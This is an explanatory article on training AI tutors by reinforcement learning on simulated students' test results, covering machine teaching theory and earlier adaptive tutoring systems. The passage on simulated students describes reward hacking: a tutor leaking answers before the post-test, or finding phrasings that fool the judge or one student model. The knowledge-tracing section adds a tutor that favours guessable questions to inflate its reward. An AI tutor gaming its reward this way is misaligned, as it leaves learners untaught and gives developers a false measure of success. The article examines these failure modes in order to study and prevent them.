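# Training AI Tutors by Reinforcement Learning on Simulated Students' Learning

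## What it means to train a tutor on a student's later success

An AI tutor is a program that helps a person learn a subject by discussing it with them. Most today run on a large language model, a system that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a conversation. Developers usually get the model to teach by writing instructions for it or training it on tutoring transcripts. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. They have the model tutor a simulated student, test the student afterwards, and adjust the model to behave more like it did in the conversations that preceded good test results.

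What a tutor learns from training depends on what counts as doing well. Suppose Ana and Ben are each asked for 5/6 − 1/3, and both subtract the tops and the bottoms and write 4/3. Ana's tutor tells her that the answer is 1/2, since 1/3 is the same as 2/6, and 5/6 − 2/6 leaves 3/6. Ana writes 1/2. Ben's tutor asks him whether 4/3 is more or less than the 5/6 he started with. Ben says it is more and realizes he has made a mistake. The tutor then asks what he could do before subtracting, and Ben turns both fractions into twelfths and gets 6/12, or 1/2. Both students now have the right answer. But when each is given 7/8 − 1/4 to solve without a tutor, Ana subtracts tops and bottoms again and writes 6/4, while Ben finds a common denominator and writes 5/8.

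### Help now and ability later

Ana and Ben are invented, but *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on real people. The researchers recruited 354 American adults online and gave them twelve fraction problems, the easiest of which were like 5/6 − 1/3. About half, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar, loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. On average, people who had used the sidebar version solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while people who had worked unaided throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

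Part of that gap may come from how the researchers cleaned the data. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, and a weak participant could reach three with GPT-5 but not without it. Their second experiment, with 667 people, screened participants on an unaided pretest instead. The gap shrank to 71% with GPT-5 against 77% without it, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Participants who said they mostly asked the assistant for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group with no assistant. Participants chose how to use GPT-5, so these last figures don't prove that asking for answers caused the drop, although the groups had similar pretest scores.

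Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, found a similar pattern in nearly a thousand high-school students. Some classes practised maths with a plain GPT-4 chat, some with a version that was given teachers' solutions and told to give only hints, and some with just their books. Compared with the classes that used books, plain GPT-4 raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades on the later, unaided exam by 17%. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, explains that teachers had paired every exam problem with a very similar practice problem, so the exam tested exactly what Ana could not do. The most common message from students to plain GPT-4 was "What is the answer?", and these students did not notice that they had learned less.

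The result for the hint-giving version matters more for training a tutor. This version raised practice grades by 127%, yet its students' exam grades were indistinguishable from those of the classes with books. Telling the model to hold back answers removed the harm, but the researchers found no gain in what students could do alone. Anyone judging the tutor only by practice grades would have thought it very successful.

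Psychologists have long distinguished learning from performance. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge that support long-term retention and transfer, which is the use of what one has learned in a new setting. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or immediately after it. Either can improve without the other. In one older experiment reviewed in the paper, people practised climbing a ladder, and those who got little rest between attempts climbed fewer rungs during training. On a later test, they did as well as those who had rested more.

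Taken strictly, this definition also counts the three final fraction problems and the school exam as performance, because they came within minutes of the practice. They are still far better evidence than the practice scores, because the student no longer had help. A test some weeks later, on problems that need the same idea in a different form, would be better still. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) presents TutorRL, a method that rewards a tutor for the student's success straight after the conversation, and acknowledges that true learning calls for a delayed test of this kind.

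### The assistance dilemma

Ben's tutor took a risk by asking him what to do before subtracting. If Ben had never seen equivalent fractions, the question would have left him stuck, and asking it again more gently would not have helped. A tutor has to give enough help to keep the student from getting stuck, but not so much that it does the work the student needed to do. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) takes its title from Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven's 2007 name for this trade-off.

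Koedinger and Aleven did not think either side of the trade-off was right in general. On the *Assistance dilemma* page of LearnLab, a learning-science centre in Pittsburgh, they describe it as a "central battleground of the education wars", with direct instruction and drill on one side and discovery on the other. They expected progress to come from working out which kinds of help matter, then fitting the amount to the goal of the lesson and to what the student already knows. Work on training tutors largely treats this as an optimisation problem, which means someone has to supply the quantity to optimise.

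Language models have a strong tendency to help too much, and Macina and colleagues give two reasons. First, the text that models learn from contains many questions followed directly by answers. Second, the later stage of training, in which developers reward replies that people like, usually scores one reply at a time, so a question whose value appears three turns later gets no reward and may even be penalised. Written instructions help, but nobody can write down in advance every judgement a tutor has to make. Training on tutoring transcripts tends to weaken the model's own ability to solve problems. These limits make it appealing to reward the student's later success and let the model find out how to achieve it. The same researchers trained their Eduardo tutors this way, testing the student on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden.

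### The tutor as an agent

In reinforcement learning, the program that learns is called the agent. At each step it is in a state, which is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, and it chooses an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A reward is a number that scores how things went, and an episode is one complete run. Training changes the policy to increase the average reward over many episodes.

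For a tutor, an action is one message to the student and an episode is one conversation. The policy is the language model, which takes the conversation so far and produces the next message. A rollout is a whole conversation produced by the tutor under training. The reward commonly comes once, at the end of the conversation.

Macina and colleagues write the state at turn *t* as (*P*, *y*\*, *h*ₜ, *K*), where *P* is the problem, *y*\* its correct answer, *h*ₜ the conversation up to that point and *K* what the student knows, misconceptions included. The tutor receives only *P* and *h*ₜ, so it has to solve the problem itself and guess *K* from what the student writes. A decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state is called partially observable. Ana's "1/2", for example, looks the same to the tutor whether she has understood the subtraction or copied the result. Answering a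 good question may therefore teach the student something, and the tutor also learns from the answer what the student was thinking.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues use a simpler description in which the state is just the conversation so far. This is nearly accurate for a simulated student, which is a language model whose weights don't change during training, so its next message depends on the text it is given and on chance. The tutor still has to learn how the student will respond to that text. The simpler description fails for a child, because two children can write identical messages but have had quite different schooling, which affects how they handle the next problem.

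### One round of training

The published methods differ in their details, but a general version of the loop has five steps.

1. The student attempts a problem alone, several times over, before any tutoring. The share of correct attempts is its solve rate. Say it gets 4 out of 16, or 0.25.
2. The tutor and the student talk about a problem until the tutor ends the conversation or the two reach a limit on the number of turns.
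3. The student takes a post-test, again with many attempts. Say it now gets 10 out of 16, or 0.625. The learning gain is the difference, 0.375. Some researchers divide it by the room for improvement, here 0.75, which gives 0.5 and makes gains on hard and easy problems comparable.
4. A judge model, meaning another language model with written criteria, reads the transcript and scores it or accepts or rejects it. A typical criterion is that the tutor must not have given the answer away. The verdict and the test result together make up the reward.
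5. An algorithm adjusts the tutor so that messages like those in high-reward conversations become more likely, and the loop starts again with the adjusted tutor.

The post-test in step 3 can repeat the problem from the conversation or use a new one, and the student may or may not still see the tutor's messages. If the test repeats 5/6 − 1/3 with the whole conversation in view, Ana's tutor scores at least as well as Ben's, and only the judge in step 4 can keep it from being rewarded at least as highly.

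For step 5, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The tutor holds several separate conversations about the same problem, eight in their case, and each gets one reward. The algorithm then compares every conversation with its own group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / spread of rewards in the group

The method raises the probability of everything the tutor wrote in a conversation with a positive advantage and lowers it where the advantage is negative. It does not adjust the probability of the student's words. With rewards of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, the tutor shifts towards the conversation that earned 0.8 and away from the one that earned 0.2, while the two that earned 0.5 have no effect. The method is crude in that it reinforces a useless remark in a successful conversation as strongly as the question that made the conversation succeed.

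The pre-test can cancel out when rewards are compared within a group. All the conversations in a group concern the same problem, so subtracting the same starting solve rate from every reward doesn't change the comparison. The pre-test does affect training when some rewards are fixed, such as a set score for any conversation the judge rejects. Either way, it helps weed out problems that are too easy or too hard for the student to show any gain. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues kept only problems that their student model solved in 1% to 60% of its unaided attempts.

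In the best-known form of preference training, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), developers collect pairs of replies or whole conversations, mark the better one in each pair, and train the model to make it more likely relative to the other. DPO is simpler to run and takes less compute because it needs no separate model to compute rewards and no student to respond during training. But the pairs are fixed in advance, so as the tutor changes, its conversations look less and less like the ones it is trained on. GRPO avoids this problem by generating new conversations with the current tutor at every round, which requires a student to respond to the tutor during training.

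### Why the student is a simulation

The number of conversations alone nearly rules out human students. In a typical run, Macina and colleagues make 100 updates, each using 256 conversations, 16 on each of 16 problems. Each of the 25,600 conversations is followed by 16 attempts at the post-test and six calls to the judge. The run takes 10 to 12 hours. In the school experiment, Bastani and colleagues needed a semester to collect the 2,848 student-session results in their main analysis, with a teacher and a staff member in every room.

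Besides being fast, a simulated student can be returned to the same starting point any number of times. GRPO needs this because it compares the results of different tutoring moves on the same student from the same point. Ben, by contrast, can get 5/6 − 1/3 wrong for the first time only once. The survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) also lists repeatable conversations and the chance to replay alternatives among the uses of simulated students.

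There is also an ethical reason to use simulated students. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so a tutor in training has to teach badly some of the time for the algorithm to steer it away from bad teaching. The 17% drop in exam grades gives some idea of how much that could harm a real class, and the exams in that experiment counted towards the students' final marks.

In exchange, developers get a student that resembles a child only in some ways. Macina and colleagues use a small language model that isn't told to act confused, so its mistakes are real failures to solve the problem. They acknowledge that it lacks a child's working memory and feelings, as well as the misconceptions typical of a child's stage of development. Its "knowledge" from a lesson is whatever the lesson's text enables it to do, and it loses that knowledge once the text is gone. A learning gain in this setting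 measures how much a conversation changes a model's answers, which may or may not match the effect the same conversation would have on Ben.

It also leaves room for reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in a way that defeats its purpose. The most obvious example is telling a student the answer just before testing it on the same problem. A tutor could also find phrasings that score well with the judge, or that trigger correct answers in one particular student model without helping a real person. Adak and colleagues warn that a student model with such weaknesses can reward the wrong behaviour without anyone noticing. They treat the judge and the simulated student as parts of the training method, not neutral instruments. Rising reward is therefore weak evidence of better teaching until someone tests the tutor with other students, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had not yet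 tried theirs with real students.

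## Choosing the best lesson for a learner whose rules are known

A tutor trained by reinforcement learning finds out by trial and error what helps its student. Machine teaching, an older branch of computer science, instead assumes that the teacher knows what the learner should end up knowing and exactly how the learner turns a lesson into knowledge. The teacher can then calculate the best lesson. No real teacher knows this much, but the assumption lets researchers solve small cases completely, and these cases show how much the best lesson depends on the learner.

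Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defines the problem as finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and a given target. Ordinary machine learning goes the other way, from the data to an unknown model. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write the general formula on two levels:

minimise TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η × TeachingCost(*D*)

subject to θ̂ = MachineLearning(*D*)

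*D* is the lesson, a set of examples. MachineLearning is the learner's rule, which takes in *D* and returns θ̂, the model the learner ends up with. TeachingRisk measures how far θ̂ falls short of the teacher's goal, for instance by its squared distance from the target θ\*. TeachingCost often just counts the examples, though for a human student it could also reflect how tiring each one is. The number η sets how much accuracy the teacher will give up to lower TeachingCost. The second line is the learner's own problem, which is part of the teacher's problem because the teacher has to work out what this learner would learn from a lesson in order to judge it.

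In two common variants, the teacher looks for the lesson with the lowest teaching cost that keeps the risk below a limit ε, or for the most effective lesson within a fixed limit on teaching cost. TeachingRisk can also be the learner's error rate on a test, in which case the formula doesn't need θ\*. That version is close to the reward in tutor training, with a conversation in place of *D* and a simulated student in place of MachineLearning.

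The teacher may communicate only through the lesson. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a geologist who can tell igneous rocks from sedimentary ones. The geologist can't copy that ability into a student's head, but can choose which rocks to show the student.

### Two examples instead of a thousand

Suppose a learner has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1. Items below it are white and all others are black. The learner sees some labelled items and settles on any cut-off that fits them. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) compares three ways of getting the learner's cut-off to within a small distance ε of the true one.

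If the items arrive at random, the learner can only place the cut-off somewhere in the gap between the highest white item and the lowest black one. With *n* items the average gap is 1/(*n* + 1), so the learner needs about 1/ε of them, or roughly 1,000 for ε = 0.001. A learner that picks its own questions can always ask about the middle of the remaining gap. Each answer halves the gap, so about log₂(1/ε) questions are enough, or 10 in this case. A teacher who already knows the cut-off needs only two examples, however small ε is. For a cut-off of 0.3, the teacher can show a white item at 0.2995 and a black one at 0.3005.

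This lesson assumes that the learner can tell 0.2995 from 0.3005. Zhu also works out the case of a learner with poor perception, for whom two items take more effort to tell apart the closer together they are. If that effort is *c* divided by the gap, the best gap is *c*. The teacher gives up some precision to make the examples easier to distinguish.

The size of the smallest lesson is also a measure of how hard something is to teach. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, a report whose journal version appeared in 1995, call this measure the teaching dimension. They start with a class of concepts, each of which labels every item as positive or negative. A teaching sequence for a concept is a list of labelled examples that fits this concept and no other in the class. The teaching dimension of the class is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever concept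 needs the longest one:

TD(*C*) = max over concepts *c* in *C* of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for *c*)

Suppose a learner knows that at most one of ten mushrooms is poisonous. If the third is poisonous, the teacher only needs to show that one. If none is, the teacher has to show all ten, because after nine safe mushrooms the tenth could still be poisonous. The teaching dimension, which is the number of examples needed for the hardest possibility, is therefore 10, although each of the other ten possibilities needs only one example. Goldman and Kearns prove that whenever a class of possibilities (concepts) has the highest teaching dimension its size allows, as this one does, removing one concept lowers the teaching dimension to 1.

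In this theory, the teacher only needs to know that the learner picks a concept consistent with the examples. A teaching sequence must work for every such learner, so it has to be long enough for the least cooperative one. Finding the shortest sequence can also take a lot of computation. Goldman and Kearns show that it is equivalent to minimum set cover, the hard problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible.

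### The right lesson for the wrong learner

Many learners have an opinion before the lesson starts. Say the teacher wants a learner to believe that some quantity equals 1. The learner begins with the prior N(0, 1), a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 1, and it assumes that each observation is the true value plus random noise, also with variance 1. It therefore gives its prior guess of 0 the same weight as a single observation *x*, and its new estimate is halfway between them:

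estimate = (0 + *x*) / 2 = *x* / 2

If the teacher shows the target value, 1, the learner ends up at 0.5. The best single example is 2. Zhu derives the general rule and calls the effect overshoot. For this learner, *n* examples should add up to *n* + 1, so four examples should average 1.25. The more examples the teacher can give, the less it needs to exaggerate.

The same thing happens with categories. In another of Zhu's cases, the true proportions of three categories are 10%, 30% and 60%, and the learner starts out strongly inclined towards the first. With ten examples to give, a lesson that matched the true proportions would use one, three and six. The calculated best lesson uses zero, two and eight, because the learner already overestimates the first category. If the objective penalises teaching effort, the best lesson for a learner with a very firm prior can be no lesson at all, because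 the small change in beliefs doesn't justify the effort of giving even one example.

A different learner, one that has no prior and averages what it sees, would conclude from the example 2 that the quantity is 2. Showing it 1 would have taught it perfectly. The optimal lesson for the first learner thus leaves the second off by 1, twice the error that the naive lesson causes in the first. Zhu and colleagues describe a similar case in which the teacher knows the kind of learner but has one setting wrong. The learner fits a line through the origin but shrinks its slope towards zero. The teacher wants a slope of 1, so it shows the point (1, 2) to compensate. The learner shrinks twice as strongly as the teacher assumed and arrives at a slope of 2/3.

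The point (1, 2) isn't on the line the teacher wants the learner to find. Zhu and colleagues use the term "lying teacher" for a teacher who may give an example any label, and they note that this could raise ethical questions in education.

A longer lesson would have been safer. After 99 examples that all equal 1, the learner with the prior believes 0.99 and the averaging learner believes 1, so it matters little which of them the teacher has. The very short lesson is efficient because it corrects for one learner's particular bias, and the same correction causes an error in a learner who doesn't share that bias. A tutor closely fitted to one simulated student runs the same risk when it teaches a real one.

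### When the lesson is a code for the answer

The cut-off lesson needs two examples only if the learner treats them as ordinary data. If teacher and learner have agreed beforehand that the teacher will show the cut-off itself, one example is enough. They could even number all the concepts and items, and teach concept 17 by showing item 17, whatever its label. Theorists call this collusion, or a coding trick. Any class that they can number this way would have a teaching dimension of 1, so the measure would no longer reflect how hard anything is to teach.

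Goldman and Kearns avoid it by making the lesson work for every consistent learner, including those that never agreed to a code. That is why the ten safe mushrooms need ten examples, although a learner that expected some help might reasonably think that a poisonous one would have come first. Goldman and Mathias (1993), in *Teaching a Smarter Learner*, set out to remove such oddities. The 1996 version of their work has a condition that most later models adopted, and Simon and Telle (2026), in *Matching based Parameters*, still describe many teaching models as keeping to it. Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019), in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, put the condition in two parts:

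1. Every example in the lesson for a concept carries the label that the concept gives it.
2. The learner identifies the concept from the lesson, and also from any larger set of examples that contains the lesson and is still true of the concept.

A learner that has reached the right answer must keep it when given more true information, so the teacher can't communicate anything by leaving information out.

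*Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) gives a small case that breaks the condition. Three items are in a row, with white ones before black ones, so the cut-off can fall in four places. A teacher and learner might agree that "the first item is white" means the cut-off comes right after the first item, and that "the third item is black" means it comes right after the second. Each lesson works by itself, but both statements are true of both cut-offs, so a learner that hears both would have to give two different answers at once.

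A different agreement about the same three items passes. The teacher shows the first black item, or the last white one if none are black, and the learner puts the cut-off just before the first black item it has seen. More true examples never change the learner's answer, because no black item comes earlier. Kirkpatrick and colleagues prove that a suitable learner exists exactly when no two concepts are each consistent with the other's lesson. The mushrooms also pass. The teacher shows the poisonous one if there is one and any safe one otherwise, and one example is enough in all eleven cases.

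The condition permits some prior agreement between teacher and learner, as long as it still works when the learner is given additional facts. Zilles and colleagues object that the condition is also too strict, because a learner who knows that the teacher is helpful has good reason to draw conclusions from the choice of examples. They propose instead that lessons may not depend on the order or naming of the items and concepts. Researchers have not settled on one definition. The 1996 condition is still useful for thinking about tutor training. For example, a phrase would fail the condition if it made one student model answer correctly only as long as no other true statement came up in the conversation.

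### One example at a time

In all these cases the teacher hands over the lesson in one go. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, study a learner that changes a little after each example, and a teacher that checks on it before choosing the next. The learner uses gradient descent: it adjusts its parameters in the direction that reduces its error on the current example, and a learning rate controls the size of the step. An "omniscient" teacher, which knows the parameters, the learning rate and the learner's measure of error, can calculate the effect of any example on the distance between the learner and the target:

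new squared distance = old squared distance + rate² × difficulty − 2 × rate × usefulness

Difficulty is the squared size of the gradient, which is large when the example takes the learner by surprise. Usefulness is high when the correction is large and points towards the target. For a worked case, let the learner predict *y* as a slope times *x*, starting from a slope of 0, with a target slope of 1, half the squared error as its measure of error and a learning rate of 1/4. The teacher can show any of three points on the correct line:

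| Example (*x*, *y*) | Difficulty | Usefulness | Learner's new slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| (2, 2) | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| (3, 3) | 81 | 9 | 2.25 |

The last example has the highest usefulness, but it is so difficult that the learner overshoots the target and ends up further from it than it began. The middle example brings the learner to the target in one step.

With more parameters and a limited stock of examples, teaching takes many rounds. The teacher then tends to choose easy examples early on, when the learner's corrections are large anyway, and harder ones near the end. This teacher is greedy, choosing only the best next example, so its choices could in principle leave the learner worse off later. Liu, Dai and colleagues prove that the greedy teacher is never slower than random examples if, of any two learners, the one closer to the target is still closer after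 each takes its best next step. This condition holds for squared error when the examples are of limited size. If the teacher can also construct any example within that limit, then for many common measures of error the number of examples it needs grows only with log(1/ε).

### People and the two-example lesson

*Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* (Patil, Zhu and colleagues, 2014) tested calculated lessons on people who had to sort horizontal lines into two categories by length. The researchers modeled the learner with the Generalized Context Model, which compares a new line with remembered examples and gives more weight to similar ones. One parameter represents how much a person can retrieve from memory when deciding. The researchers fitted the model to data from an earlier experiment on people, which gave a low-capacity learner, and then made a high-capacity version by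 raising that parameter tenfold.

They prepared lessons of 20 lines each. Clump-Far, the best lesson for the low-capacity learner, bunches the examples of each category far from the boundary. Clump-Near bunches them close to it, much like the two-example lesson for the cut-off. Spread spaces them out evenly, and Random draws them by chance, with labels that are sometimes misleading near the boundary. The model predicted these error rates on a test of 60 lines:

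| Lesson | Low-capacity learner | High-capacity learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clump-Far | 0.245 | 0.216 |
| Spread | 0.261 | 0.216 |
| Clump-Near | 0.397 | 0.216 |
| Random (average) | 0.332 | 0.262 |

The categories overlap, so the lowest possible error is 0.216. All three designed lessons bring the high-capacity learner to this minimum, but Clump-Near is worse than randomly chosen examples for the low-capacity learner.

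Patil and colleagues then assigned 600 American adults, recruited online, to one of the four lessons. Each person saw the 20 lines one by one with feedback, then sorted the 60 test lines without it. People did best after Clump-Far and Spread, less well after Random, and worst after Clump-Near. This is more likely because similar examples from opposite categories get mixed up in memory than because of poor eyesight. When participants saw the two lines nearest the boundary in Clump-Near side by side, 97% could tell which was longer.

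This is good evidence that a lesson calculated for a learner with perfect recall can teach people worse than a lesson with no design. The evidence that the calculation found the *best* lesson is weaker, because Clump-Far did not differ significantly from Spread, which resembles a lesson that earlier researchers had designed by intuition. The task was also very simple, and the test came immediately after the training.

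### When the teacher is unsure about the learner

Patil and colleagues could fit their model to people who had done nearly the same task, but a teacher usually has less information. Zhu and colleagues describe two ways to choose one lesson for several possible learners: minimise the risk for whichever learner does worst, or minimise the average risk, weighted by how likely each learner is.

Both approaches leave some error whichever learner the student is, as the example of the quantity that equals 1 shows. The student is either the learner with the prior, which halves a single observation, or the one that takes it at face value. To make the larger of the two possible errors as small as possible, the teacher should show 4/3. The first learner then believes 2/3 and the second 4/3, so each is off by 1/3. If the two learners are equally likely and the teacher minimises the average squared error,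 the best example is 1.2, which leads the first to believe 0.6 and the second 1.2.

The teacher can do better by asking a question. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the teacher have the learner make a prediction during the lesson and use the reply to update its model of the learner. In this case, the teacher can show 1 and ask for the student's estimate. A reply of 1 means that the student averages, and the lesson is over. A reply of 0.5 means that the student has the prior, and a second example of 2 brings the estimate to (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1. The teacher can now teach either student perfectly with one question and at most two examples. Real replies are noisier, and there are more than two kinds of student.

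*Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017) extends the idea to learners whose parameters the teacher can't see. The teacher asks the learner questions and estimates its state from the answers. This teacher usually matches the speed of an omniscient one, even when the questions are counted. The exception is when different internal states can produce the same answer and the teacher can only rescale examples from a fixed pool. This is a concern because ordinary teaching is similar, with ambiguous answers from children and exercises from a book.

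Juba and Williams, in *Massive Online Teaching to Bounded Learners*, look for one sequence of examples that a teacher can broadcast to every consistent learner with limited memory, instead of fitting the lesson to each learner. Zhu and colleagues also describe a model-free teacher, which assumes nothing about the learner's algorithm. It tries a lesson, observes only the resulting risk and then tries another. Training a tutor on a simulated student's test results is a version of this, except that the tutor can adapt to each reply, so training searches for a policy instead of a fixed lesson. Developers of tutoring software were treating teaching this way, as planning under uncertainty, before language models could hold the conversation.

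## Reinforcement learning in tutoring software before language models

A vocabulary program has an easier task than a conversational tutor. It only chooses which word to ask about next, and each reply is either right or wrong. *Optimizing the Learning of a Second-Language Vocabulary* (Atkinson, 1972) used this setting to test whether a program that tracks a student's memory can choose which words to study better than the student can.

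The participants were 120 Stanford students who knew no German. They had about two hours to learn 84 German nouns, arranged in seven lists of twelve. On each of 336 trials a list came up on a screen, the student tried to translate one word from it, and the computer then typed the correct translation. Atkinson assigned 30 students at random to each of four ways of choosing the word, and tested everyone on all 84 words a week later:

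| How the next word was chosen | Correct after a week |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 38% |
| By the student | 58% |
| By a memory model that treats all words as equally hard | 54% |
| By the same model with separate settings for each word | 79% |

The best program thus left students knowing about 66 words a week later, compared with 49 for students who chose for themselves and 32 for random order. The ranking by correct answers during the session was exactly the reverse, with random order first because the computer often asked those students for words they already knew. Rewarding a program for correct answers during practice would therefore have favored random order, the method that taught the least.

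In Atkinson's model, each word is in one of three states for each student: unknown, known temporarily or known permanently. Studying a word can move it to a better state. A word known only temporarily can slip back to unknown when the student gets some other word wrong, and Atkinson assumed that it would be gone by the following week. The program uses the student's past answers to work out how likely each word is to be in each state. It then picks the word on the current list with the highest value of

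P(temporary) × *x* + P(unknown) × *y*

where *x* and *y* are the chances that one more trial makes the word permanent from each of those states. This rule looks only one trial ahead. Planning the whole session would have taken too long even on a large computer of the time, and simulations suggested that little would be lost.

The two model-based programs differed only in their settings. One used the same five for every word, while the other used five for each word, 420 in all, which Atkinson had estimated from a pilot study. With the shared settings, the model did about as well as students choosing for themselves, so its advantage depended on good data about which words were hard.

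Atkinson (1972), in *Ingredients for a Theory of Instruction*, listed what this kind of calculation needs: a model of how people learn, a set of permitted teaching actions, an objective, and a scale for weighing the costs of the actions against the value of reaching the objective. These correspond closely to the parts of a reinforcement learning problem. The model of how people learn is the hardest part to supply for schoolwork.

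### Estimating a skill from right and wrong answers

In Atkinson's model, students never translate an unknown word correctly. That is a reasonable assumption for German nouns, but a child who can't subtract fractions may still guess the right answer, and one who can may make a careless mistake. Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in the 1990s, allows for both. It became a standard way for tutoring software to decide when a student has practised a skill enough.

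The model treats a skill as either known or unknown and, in its usual form, ignores forgetting. It has four settings: the chance that the student knows the skill at the start, the chance of a correct guess without it, the chance of a slip despite knowing it, and the chance of learning it from one problem. Suppose the software gives Ben a 0.40 chance of knowing how to subtract fractions with different denominators, with guess 0.2, slip 0.1 and learning rate 0.2. He gets the next problem right, and the software updates its estimate in two steps:

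1. Ben could have known the skill and not slipped, which has probability 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36, or he could have guessed, which has probability 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.12. The chance that he knew it is therefore 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75.
2. If he didn't know it, he may have learned it from this problem. That adds 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, so the new estimate is 0.80.

A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate to 0.26. Such software typically moves on to another skill when the estimate passes 0.95. A second correct answer from Ben raises the estimate to 0.96, so the program stops giving him these problems.

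Now suppose the problems are multiple-choice with two options, and the true guess rate is 0.5. If everything else stays the same, the correct estimates are much lower:

| Correct answers in a row | Estimate with guess 0.2 | Estimate with guess 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The program still stops after two problems. It estimates that 96% of students who get their first two problems right know the skill, but the real figure is 81%. Simulated students would not reveal the error if they ran on the same settings, because they would guess correctly only 20% of the time, the same rate the program uses in its estimate.

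The problem gets worse if the estimate is also the reward. Suppose a tutor can ask open or true-or-false questions, the software assumes a guess rate of 0.2 for both, and the tutor earns a point whenever a student's estimate passes 0.95. Suppose also that a student starts with an estimate of 0.40 but doesn't know the skill and learns nothing from either kind of question. This student would get the first two questions right 4% of the time if they were open and 25% of the time if they were true-or-false. A tutor trained on real answers would learn to favor true-or-false questions, and its reward would rise without anyone learning more.

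A learning rate that is too high causes a similar error. The model in the example assumes that each problem teaches the skill to a fifth of the students who lack it, so its estimate never falls below 0.20, even for a student who gets every problem wrong.

### Planning when the learner's state is hidden

Knowledge tracing estimates what a student knows but doesn't determine what to teach next. The usual rule, to keep practising until the estimate passes a threshold, is one possible policy. A more general approach treats teaching as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the teacher keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each thing the student might currently think. The teacher updates this belief after each answer by the same reasoning as in Ben's case. It then looks for the action with the best expected result, taking into account what it may learn about the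 student along the way.

Research on teaching also helped start the study of POMDPs. Edward Sondik's 1971 dissertation, apparently the first formal treatment of planning in POMDPs, was inspired by his supervisor Richard Smallwood's results on optimal teaching strategies.

*Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning* (Rafferty, Brunskill and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to two small learning tasks. In one, the learner had to work out which number each letter stood for from sums such as A + B = 5. In the other, the learner had to discover a rule, such as "multiples of seven" or "between 64 and 83", from numbers that did or didn't fit it. The teacher could show an example, which taught the learner but gave the teacher no information about what the learner knew; ask a quiz question, which did the reverse; or ask a question and then give the correct answer. The aim was to get the learner to the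 right answer in the least total time, based on how long each action usually took.

The teacher also needed a model of how the learner revises its guesses, and Rafferty and colleagues compared three. A smaller version of the letter task shows how they differ. A, B and C stand for 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the true code is A = 2, B = 3, C = 1. The teacher shows A + B = 5, which leaves two possible codes, and the learner settles on the wrong one, A = 3, B = 2, C = 1. The teacher then shows A + C = 3, which contradicts that guess.

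- A learner without memory jumps to any code that fits the latest sum. Half the time this is the true code, and half the time it is A = 1, B = 3, C = 2, which contradicts the first sum.
- A learner with memory also holds one code at a time, but checks it against the earlier sums it remembers. It arrives at the true code.
- A "continuous" learner never settles on a single guess. It keeps a probability for every code and rules out those that don't fit, so it too arrives at the true code.

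All three models also include some random error. If a teacher assumes that its student is the third learner, it would treat two sums as enough, but it would be wrong half the time if the student were the first learner. It could discover this by asking a quiz question, but it has little reason to spend time on one if its model predicts that the student already knows the answer.

Finding the best action for every possible belief would take far too much computation. Instead, the teacher looks a few steps ahead, simulating the possible answers to a random sample of actions at each step, then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost.

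Rafferty and colleagues tested the policies on people as well as in simulation, and found that planning could speed up learning in both tasks compared with baseline teaching. The policies generally beat random choice, but the best learner model depended on what people were learning, and no single model produced a policy that beat the baselines on every task.

Brückner and Nioche (2020), in *[Re] Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, rebuilt the method and repeated the simulations. Their results for the letter task were close to the originals in all but one case. In the number task, the planned policies beat random teaching but had no clear advantage over a simpler rule that always chooses the most informative action. The policy based on the continuous learner model tended to overestimate what students knew and fail to detect when they had not understood. The simulations do not measure how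 much time planning saves for people, but they show that much of its benefit may be available without looking ahead.

### How often the trained policies helped

A 2019 review examined whether reinforcement learning was effective at choosing what students do next. The reviewers took up the question after two of their own experiments with software for teaching fractions failed to beat their baselines. They found 34 papers with 41 controlled studies on human learners, going back to the 1960s. In 21 of the studies, at least one trained policy did significantly better than every baseline. Ten found no significant difference, one found that a baseline did better, and the rest had mixed results or found a benefit only for weaker students.

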